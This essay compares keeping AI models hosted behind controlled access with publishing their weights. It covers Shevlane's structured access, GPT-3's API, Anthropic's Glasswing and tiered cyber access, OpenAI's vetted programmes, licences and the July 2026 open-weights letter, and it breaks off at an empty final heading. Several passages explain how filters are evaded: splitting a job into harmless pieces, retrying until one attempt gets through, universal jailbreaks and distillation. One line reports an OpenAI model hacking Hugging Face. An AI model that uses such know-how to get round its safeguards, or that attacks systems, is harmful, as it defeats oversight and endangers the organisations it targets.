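Some people in AI want the most capable models to stay hosted, however well the early stages of release go. The developer can then always change what the model will do and shut out people who abuse it, and never has to judge when publishing the weights would be safe.

### Shevlane's argument for structured access

Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, calls this arrangement "structured access" in his 2022 paper of the same name. He points out that a model is both information and a tool. People can copy and inspect the file of weights, and with the right computer they can also use it to write essays or sort social media posts. A developer who publishes the weights hands over both, while a hosted service lets people use the tool without the information they would need to alter or rebuild it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens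 only certain rooms of a building.

A developer could instead publish part of the information and hold back the rest. Shevlane doubts that this works for a technology with both good and bad uses, because people end up knowing either too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could run the full chatbot, which still gave offensive replies. Shevlane sees a similar flaw in the staged release of GPT-2. The smaller versions were worse at writing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else, and people could still retrain them.

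Structured access combines limits on use with limits on modification. A developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data or refuse customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Neither measure would last if customers could retrain the model or build their own copy, so the developer has to prevent both. Shevlane considered ways to do this for downloadable models, such as encrypted weights that need a secret key, but called it an uphill struggle. Prevention is much easier when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the user never has a copy to modify.

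Hosting a model loses some of the advantages of open software, and Shevlane wanted developers to restore what they could. A provider could fine-tune a model for a customer after checking the request. It could also run an outside researcher's software for studying the model's internals and send back the results. Small labs that can't afford to run a service could put their models on a shared platform, where expert staff would decide who gets access to what.

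### Why OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API

Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in June 2020, seven months after publishing the last of the GPT-2 weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and OpenAI offered it only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help pay for its research. Few organisations could run models this large, so an API would make them available to smaller businesses. And because nobody could predict every use, OpenAI thought it safer to widen access over time than to publish a model and be unable to adjust access afterwards.

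Only the concern about misuse is a safety argument for withholding the weights. The cost of running GPT-3 was a good reason to offer an API, but a company can both offer an API and publish the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The need for revenue was a reason to withhold the weights, since competitors could have sold access to GPT-3 if it had been published. OpenAI was open about this motive, and it had a large investor to satisfy. Fortune (2020) reported that Microsoft had put $1 billion into the company and become its preferred partner for commercialising new AI.

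OpenAI began with a private trial and reviewed each customer's product before launch. It asked how open-ended the product was, who would use it, and what the customer would do about misuse. OpenAI generally accepted uses such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others such as spam, and judged cases like social media posts one by one. It preferred narrow products. For instance, a customer could put a few sample questions and answers before each user's question so that GPT-3 would answer mathematics questions and decline others.

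It was hard to give every applicant this much individual attention. Tens of thousands applied to OpenAI's academic access programme, which started with a very small number of researchers. OpenAI later opened the API to the public. According to ITPro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*, the company said GPT-3 had become better at following instructions and stricter content filters had helped its customers limit abuse.

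After two years of running the API, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. That supports its original reason for hosting, since a developer that hosts its model can change its rules in response to the misuse it sees.

### How a provider controls a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can first stop someone who wants its help to break into a company's network when they open an account. For its vetted security programme, Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government ID and may ask for a live selfie, according to its help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. Checks like these deter people who need to stay anonymous and make it harder for banned users to return. They are less effective against a criminal with a stolen identity, a verified employee who turns to crime, or a hacker who takes over a verified account. To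 make takeovers harder, Anthropic requires organisations in the programme to use multi-factor authentication and to replace their API keys, which work like passwords for software, at least every seven days.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send. They work best against misuse that needs large volumes, such as spam or distillation, which means training a competing model on the hosted model's answers. If copying a model took 10 million answers and each account could get 1,000 a day, one account would take about 27 years, but 10,000 accounts would take a day. The protection therefore depends on the provider's ability to spot linked accounts. Rate limits do almost nothing to stop someone who needs only one good answer, such as a burglar.

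Filters check users' requests and the model's replies. An output filter can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. But filters can miss requests in unusual wording, or a large job that a user has split into harmless-looking pieces. They also can't determine whether a user owns the network that a request involves.

The launch tests of Claude Fable 5 show how good these filters had become by June 2026. Anthropic reported that an outside partner sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known tricks for evading safeguards, and that Fable complied with none of them. Outside testers also spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. But the British testing institute UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic thinks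 it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

Even a good filter can still fail if an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses one harmful request in 20, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one request through. If the provider bans the account after three attempts, the chance falls to 14%. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so their chances may be better. They can also get around a ban by opening new accounts, unless the provider checks identities well.

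The provider can search its logs for patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses, partly to find attacks that extend over many requests. But customers with confidential data then have to trust Anthropic's promise to delete the data on schedule in almost all cases and not to train on it. A user may still get what they want before anyone reads the logs, or do part of the work with another company's model.

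When a provider finds misuse, it can close the account. OpenAI (2024), in a comment to a US government agency, wrote that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could neither observe them nor cut them off. Closing an account doesn't undo the help the hackers have already received, though, or stop them from switching to a different model.

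Finally, the provider of a hosted model can repair its safeguards after release. Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of the filters for its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. The testers found weaknesses before and after the models' release, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the filters.

All these controls work only while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the controls, so a hosted release is only as safe as the developer's computer security.

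### Extra permissions for vetted users

A filter strict enough for the public can hinder a security team, because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. In 2026, developers increasingly checked who users were and gave approved users more freedom.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differ by level of access. A user asks for working attack code for a published flaw in React Server Components, a piece of web software. The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses or offers something safer, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. For a user in OpenAI's vetted programme, the same model writes the attack code and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but refuses if that user then asks it to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group of approved users, writes software to carry out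 that attack.

The sample request doesn't show that the user has permission to attack the website. At that access level, OpenAI relies mainly on vetting users and monitoring what they do. It described GPT-5.5-Cyber as more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not significantly more capable, so the vetting mostly determines how much of an existing ability someone can use.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. It had found that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated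 tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Project Glasswing gave access to the model to organisations whose software many others depend on. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

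The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published figures for each step from finding a flaw to fixing it.

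| Open-source scan, 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them. About 14% of the reported flaws had a known patch. Anthropic expected more patches soon, because it was still early in the 90 days it normally gives maintainers before publishing a flaw. It also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers had made without announcing them. But it acknowledged that it was adding to the load on already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

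The low number of patches strengthens the argument for keeping the model hosted. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have used the model to search for the same flaws. In late May, about 455 of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch.

By October the totals were much larger. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), and Anthropic's own scans had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 patches, or about 7% of the flaws.

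That percentage is only a rough guide. The partners' figures come from a survey with 33 responses, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that organisations classified their findings differently. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. It is also hard to say how many of these flaws the partners would have found with models that were already public, or how many attacks the repairs prevented. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

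### OpenAI's wider doors

One week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. It can also examine a compiled program for malware and weaknesses without the source code. OpenAI planned to extend its vetted-access programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could apply through their OpenAI representative, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Approved users got fewer refusals from OpenAI's existing models but needed further checks to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which went first to a limited group of security companies, organisations and researchers.

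Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the release as a move from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria and automated checks to replace case-by-case decisions.

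OpenAI could offer access more widely because it had already released GPT-5.4 to the public with safeguards and was restricting only a more permissive version, whereas Anthropic was restricting abilities that it did not yet offer the public. The two companies' results are also hard to compare. OpenAI reported that Codex Security, its tool for finding and repairing flaws, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious ones, but that tool is a separate product from GPT-5.4-Cyber.

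OpenAI set stricter conditions for GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model it introduced two days later to help scientists review evidence, form hypotheses and plan experiments. According to The Decoder, only business customers in the United States could apply at first. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Other users did not get GPT-Rosalind, but they could use a free plugin that, according to OpenAI, connects its models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

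### The same model for the public

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to vetted Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 to everyone else. When Fable's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, they route it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. In early use, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the rest, public users had effectively the same model as the vetted partners.

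Anthropic could set the filters cautiously because sending a harmless request to a weaker model annoys users less than refusing it. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and expected to redirect fewer harmless requests over time.

Anthropic's public account of its safeguards changed within a week. On 2 June, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 and described the safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic had been working on them for months, and the final test results may have arrived that week. But Anthropic, like OpenAI with GPT-2, had not said in advance what result would be good enough.

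### Finished work without the model

In August, Anthropic began to offer some customers the results of Mythos 5's work without letting them talk to the model. Businesses could have it scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they could not ask it for an attack. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the greatest risk arises when a user can steer the model directly.

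Shevlane had used a similar example from biology. Some laboratories print DNA to order, and they have to screen the orders so that nobody gets the ingredients of a weapon. The customer receives the DNA without using the printer. This kind of service can reach far more people than direct access can, but it suits only tasks the provider has planned for. It also carries some risk. For example, a service that lists the flaws in a piece of code would help an attacker who had stolen that code.

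In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its other programme for security professionals and created three tiers of vetted access. To test the tiers, it had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, five times each under each tier's safeguards.

| Access | Who may apply | Examples of permitted work | Attempts blocked (of 50) | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
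| Public | No application needed | Reviewing code, patching known flaws | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, confirming flaws | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | 0 | 34 |
| Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on power grids or flight systems | No safeguards in the test | 67.6% success rate |

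The filters produce sharply different results between tiers, at least on these ten tasks. In the Red Team tier, 34 attempts were completed (68%), about the same as with no safeguards. Anthropic still blocks some actions for these users, such as deploying ransomware, and it bans extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier. For most other attacks, it relies on vetting the organisation properly and watching the logs.

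Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies accepting this risk on the grounds that the skills that help a security team find and fix a flaw can also help a criminal exploit it, so a model that was safe for anyone to use would be of little use to professionals.

### Amodei on open weights

A company that sells hosted access has a commercial interest in restricting free alternatives. In July 2026, news reports suggested that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good.

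Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Publishing the weights makes no difference to that danger, and the worst case might be a model trained in secret. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems, meaning they might act against their developers' intentions. For these dangers, he thought open weights could carry more risk than closed ones, because developers can't easily monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

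Amodei proposed three other measures. The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and governments should act against industrial-scale distillation. Safety testing before release should be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thought the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to some of it out of self-interest.

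He agreed with much of the open letter, including its points about competition and customers' control over their own systems. But he disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample was biology. He wanted tests to settle such questions and acknowledged that new training methods might make open-weight models safer.

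This position is more moderate than the view that capable models should always stay hosted. But the same test could affect the two kinds of release very differently, because a hosted model can pass with its filters on, while an open-weight model should have to pass without them. A model like Mythos 5 might therefore pass as a hosted service and fail as a download. Amodei did not say how bad a result would have to be to prevent a release, and that threshold would largely determine how much his proposal restricts open weights. Anthropic would probably gain commercially from a strict threshold, but its own models would have to take the tests too.

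### Hosted models are misused too

The hackers that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out were using hosted models, and so were the people that Anthropic banned over possible work on biological weapons. Hosting also makes some misuse easier, because a criminal who can't afford the 64 processors that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 can rent time on an equally powerful hosted model for a few dollars.

The number of accounts a company bans is a poor measure of how well its controls work. If it catches 100 people misusing its model, it has missed another 100 if those are half of the total, but 1,900 if they are one in 20. Outsiders rarely know what share the company catches, and the company may not know either. Comparing hosted models with open-weight ones is harder still, because developers have no logs from people who run a model on their own machines. A hosted model may appear to attract more abuse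 simply because someone is monitoring its use.

Shevlane and OpenAI argued that a provider can notice some misuse and respond, and the bans are examples of that. The objection refutes the stronger claim that hosting prevents misuse, but not their argument. OpenAI has never treated this argument as a reason to host everything. In the same 2024 comment, it wrote that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open weights and hosted products.

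### Who passes the vetting

Vetting tends to favour organisations that are large, well connected or already well defended. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Starting with them can be justified, since a fix to Windows or an Apple phone protects everyone who installs the update. But Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and by then it had invited about 200 organisations.

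Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, doubted that organisations with fewer resources would benefit as much. She told IT Brew (*Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*) that critical infrastructure providers in particular find it very hard to patch their systems. A model that finds 200 flaws may be of little help to a small water company whose one overworked technician has no time to patch them.

The programmes have since become easier to enter. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense tier with a paid subscription and an ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. It also offers free scans to open-source projects and has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure them. Many still can't join the upper tiers. The Red Team tier admits only organisations, which excludes freelancers who test companies' defences. A small testing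 firm without recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a year of business registration. Applicants for the Specialized tier also face a review involving the US government, which may be a problem for a power company in a country that the US government distrusts.

Some of the disadvantage to small applicants is unavoidable, because evidence of trustworthiness, such as audits, certificates and a public record, takes money and time to build. A company could admit more small applicants by asking for less proof, but it would also admit more impostors.

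Ji also asked whether AI companies should set the terms of such partnerships and invite people in. Shevlane had already answered this criticism, arguing that publishing a model doesn't give people power over how others use it. Each user can do as they like, but the public still has no say in the rules. He also doubted that wide availability helps the weak, since a worker can't, for example, install the AI system an employer uses to monitor staff and use it to monitor the employer.

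This reply supports regulated hosting better than it supports hosting as it exists. Shevlane wanted governments or independent bodies to set the standards for access, so that the public would have a say. In Anthropic's programme, the US government helps review applicants for the highest tier, but the company sets the rules and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security team that loses access this way has no copy of the model to use instead.

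## The case for open weights

A security team that has downloaded a model's weights keeps a working copy even if the developer disapproves of the team's work, closes down or receives a government order. Supporters of open weights want everyone who depends on AI to have this protection. They argue that a few providers should not decide who may use powerful models and for what, that people should be able to keep their data and tools on their own machines, and that competition lowers prices.

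Some users need this independence for practical reasons. A hospital or a law firm can analyse confidential records without sending them to another company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says open models remain important for uses including sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing. People who run a model privately also don't have to satisfy a provider's filters. Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model after an OpenAI model hacked it in July 2026, because closed models restricted security work, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

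### The July 2026 letter

The most prominent recent statement of this view is Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Amodei answered. More than 20 companies signed at first, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave a total of 235 on 2 August, and the list later grew to about 270.

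The signatories wrote that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. An organisation can use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a leading one only when a task needs it. They argued that open weights also create competition between cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers, as well as between model developers. Customers can control their own data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on a single supplier. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei qualified only one of these points, accepting that open weights create competition "at least for some use cases".

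The letter's signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once weights are released, the developer has no control over them, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The signatories respond that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

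The concern about single points of failure is valid. When the US government's directive led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost it at once. But this doesn't answer the risk that the signatories had just conceded, because the possibility of an outage at another company doesn't make a dangerous model safer to publish. They also preferred protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That works for a hosted model, which the provider can fix after the first incident, but a developer can't recall published weights after they cause harm.

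Signing did not commit anyone to publishing a model. Google and OpenAI signed after initially abstaining, but Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out that they still depend on the same closed business model as Anthropic, the only leading American lab that declined to sign. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Many signatories also had commercial reasons for their position.

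### Who pays for a free model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that running a model costs $1 per million words and that its developer charges $4 to recover the cost of training. If only the developer has the weights, customers pay $4 or use something else. If the weights are public, another company can host the same model for $1.20, because it spent nothing on training. Customers benefit, but the developer can no longer recover its costs by selling access. Anyone who publishes the weights of an expensive model therefore needs another source of money or another reason to do it.

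Open-science groups such as EleutherAI, BigScience and Ai2 have the least to lose from open weights, because they don't depend on selling access to a leading model. They publish models so that other people can study and rebuild them. EleutherAI signed the letter, but most of the other signatories are companies.

Nvidia sells the processors that run AI models, and Microsoft rents out computers that contain those processors. GZERO Media notes that both companies benefit from open models, which increase demand for chips and cloud computing. If a bank switches from a hosted model to a downloaded one, it may stop paying the model's developer, but it still needs processors. Nvidia also publishes its own models. Several smaller signatories, such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, sell access to open-weight models that other companies trained.

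Chinese laboratories have other reasons to release open weights. US export controls limit their access to the best chips, and publishing a model lets developers around the world improve it and make it run more efficiently. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that this is particularly useful to a company trying to catch or displace an incumbent. Foreign customers who would not send confidential data to a server in Beijing can run the model in their own countries. The laboratories can also sell hosted access, as Moonshot does. The Chinese government may gain influence abroad if other countries' industries come to rely on Chinese models, and President Xi Jinping has presented China's approach as fairer than the closed American one.

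OpenAI returned to open weights under competitive pressure. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, after fine-tuning it to see how dangerous others could make it. Analysts interviewed for Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy* said that developers who started with a free model might later pay for other products, and that OpenAI could reach banks and healthcare companies that can't legally risk sending sensitive data to an API. Because OpenAI kept its strongest models on its own servers, gpt-oss could bring in these customers without replacing what the company sells.

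### Meta's changes of course

Meta made the best-known corporate case for openness in 2024, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was necessary for a positive AI future because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also wrote that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not rely on selling access to models. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI* gives another motive. Meta reaches many of its users through Apple's phones, on Apple's terms, and did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way.

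In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence (AI more capable than people) would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

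Four months later, Meta changed course again. On 10 August it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, along with Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. In October it published a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters.

Safety does not explain Meta's changes of course very well. Meta became cautious in 2025, but in October 2026 it published the weights of a model from the line it had kept closed in April. Business Standard attributes the earlier retreat to the poor reception of Llama 4. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the return to open weights may be an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A company in that position gives up less by publishing its weights, since fewer customers would have paid for them.

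Advertising funds Meta's open releases. According to PPC Land (2026), which covers the advertising industry, Zuckerberg's essay uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times but never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but he promises only "some" open releases, so a business that builds on Meta's models should plan for the possibility that the company will again stop releasing them openly.

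### What a licence can still control

Developers who publish weights often try to keep some control over how people use them through the licence. A responsible-use licence such as BLOOM's lets anyone use the model but forbids certain harmful uses. Other licences limit who may use the model commercially, mostly to stop large companies from profiting at the developer's expense.

| Model | Who needs a special agreement or review | Restrictions on use |
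|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Nobody | Forbids listed harmful uses |
| Llama | Companies above a threshold of monthly users | Acceptable-use policy |
| Kimi K3 | Companies that sell access to hosted models, above $20 million in annual group revenue | Not the main condition |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies above a revenue threshold | Prohibited uses |
| GLM-5.3 | Companies that sell access to hosted models, above $10 billion in annual group revenue | Not the main condition |
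| Muse Glimmer | Nobody | None (Apache 2.0) |

The clause in GLM-5.3's licence shows how targeted these conditions can be. A company that sells models as a service must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $10 billion over any twelve months. Z.ai decides the review's scope and method, within reason. According to noze, the clause exempts products that merely contain the model and services that pass requests to another host. For everyone except the largest cloud companies, the licence works much like the permissive one Z.ai used for earlier versions.

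This security review leaves out the most likely sources of harm: criminals, small hosting companies and private users. It seems better suited to giving Z.ai bargaining power over companies the size of Amazon or Microsoft than to preventing harm. Brand and Lambert (2026) also complain in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", which leaves companies unsure whether the clause covers them. They aren't neutral about restrictions on open models, because their newsletter, Interconnects, signed the July letter, but they are right that the wording is ambiguous.

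All these licences are hard to enforce because the file works the same way whether or not the user obeys the terms. A developer first has to discover a violation, which is hard when a company runs the model on its own servers. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that weights distributed through Hugging Face give Meta no usage signal. The developer then has to show that the suspicious product uses its model, which fine-tuning can disguise. It also has to identify the user and bring a case in a court with jurisdiction over them. Even if it wins, the judgment won't retrieve copies that the user has passed on.

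Licences protect a developer's income better than they prevent misuse. They are easier to enforce against a large cloud company, which offers its models publicly, has assets to lose and employs lawyers who read licences, than against an anonymous fraudster. A ban on harmful uses therefore mainly restrains people who would probably have behaved well anyway.

Licence terms have also changed with the competition. Brand and Lambert found that in 2026 Google and Meta moved to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while the leading Chinese developers became more restrictive. This fits developers' commercial motives, since a developer that wants to win users makes its terms easy to accept, but has revenue to protect once its model is good enough for others to sell.

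### Does publishing weights spread power?

Zuckerberg argues in his essay that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, whereas courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to hackers, businesses and governments. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing.

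But the weights are of no use without a computer to run them. Two sides in a lawsuit with the same weights are not evenly matched if one can run 1,000 copies of the AI lawyer for a month and the other can run one copy for an afternoon. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg expects law enforcement and the military to stay ahead of criminals partly because they will have more computing power to run the same models. By the same reasoning, a large company would have an advantage over its customers.

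Much of the argument for open weights also supports cheap hosted access. Meta's main plan is to offer billions of people a free or affordable personal agent, with a private mode in which Meta can't see their information. That would spread the benefits of AI widely, but if the agent runs on Meta's servers, the company can still change the terms or withdraw it.

Open weights spread power over models that already exist. Muse Spark can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Reuters' *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. It uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters at a time, which reduces the computation for each word. A school or small business could own everything it needs to run the model, and Meta could not raise the price or close the account. Serving many users at once takes much more hardware and some expertise, but the school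 or business can hire any of several hosting companies to do it.

Power over the next model is much harder to spread. Business Standard reported that Meta was set to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, enough for more than 50,000 training runs like the one for the largest Olmo 3 model. When Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, people who had downloaded Llama still had it, but they had no say in what Meta trained next and no right to receive it.

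More organisations are becoming able to train a strong model, partly because of published weights. A newcomer can start from someone else's weights or train its own model by distillation. Brand and Lambert praise the quality of the latest model from Motif Technologies, a developer with far fewer resources than its competitors. But their list for September also includes models from very large companies: Nvidia, Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group. Power over training is therefore spreading to more companies, but most of them are rich. This is an improvement for anyone who fears a monopoly, though it is far from giving everyone control over the technology.

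### Openness as a business strategy

The best-known critique of these claims, *Open (for Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023), predates most of the models involved. It found that companies and others used "open" in confusing ways, often as "more aspiration or marketing than technical descriptor". It also objected that people were applying the promises of open-source software to a different kind of technology. A volunteer with a laptop can change an ordinary program's source code and rebuild it, but AI development depends on expensive resources that a few large technology companies hold, as a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023) explains. A company can publish weights without sharing those resources.

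Publishing weights can even strengthen a large company. Outsiders write tools for its model, find its faults and train people to use it, and the company can build their improvements into its next product. Sharma said that the original developer gets "an ecosystem it did not have to build entirely by itself". Openness can also help a company politically. Citizen Digital's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* observed that flexible American rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic.

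The 2024 version of the critique, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, warns that powerful actors use claims about openness to shape policy, some by presenting open AI as good for innovation and democracy and others by presenting it as a danger to safety. The warning therefore applies to companies that sell hosted access as well as to Meta.

Supporters can reasonably reply that self-interested openness still has value, because a company's motives don't determine what its customers get. A hospital with a copy of Muse Spark can keep using it whether Meta released it out of principle or self-interest. The signatories of the July letter also point out that open weights create competition in hosting, chips and applications, even when few companies train the models.

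This argument is a weaker reply to the critics' main point, that open weights do not change who controls the most expensive resources. The signatories seem to accept that publishing weights is not enough to spread power, because they also asked the government to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and tools.

### How many people use open weights

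Adoption is difficult to measure, and licences are difficult to enforce, because a developer doesn't know what happens to a model's weights after someone downloads them. A company that hosts its model can count its users. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated test may download the same file every night.

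In April 2025, Erin Yepis, an analyst at the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, told Tech Brew that three of the top five language models in the site's recent survey were open-weight. She had expected OpenAI's GPT-4o to do well because so many people use ChatGPT, but was surprised that the open models did comparably well. The survey shows that programmers were interested in open models, but not how much of their work they did with them, and the available models have changed completely since then.

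At about the same time, Chirag Dekate of the research firm Gartner said that most businesses and developers began with open-weight models because these tended to be cheaper to run. A business may still move to a hosted model if the free one proves too weak or too much trouble to maintain. Such moves have probably become less common as the gap in quality has narrowed. Matthieu Lavergne, an investor who had just written a report on open-source AI, estimated in 2025 that the gap was about a year, before the *International AI Safety Report* gave its smaller estimate.

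### A proposal to make open weights compulsory

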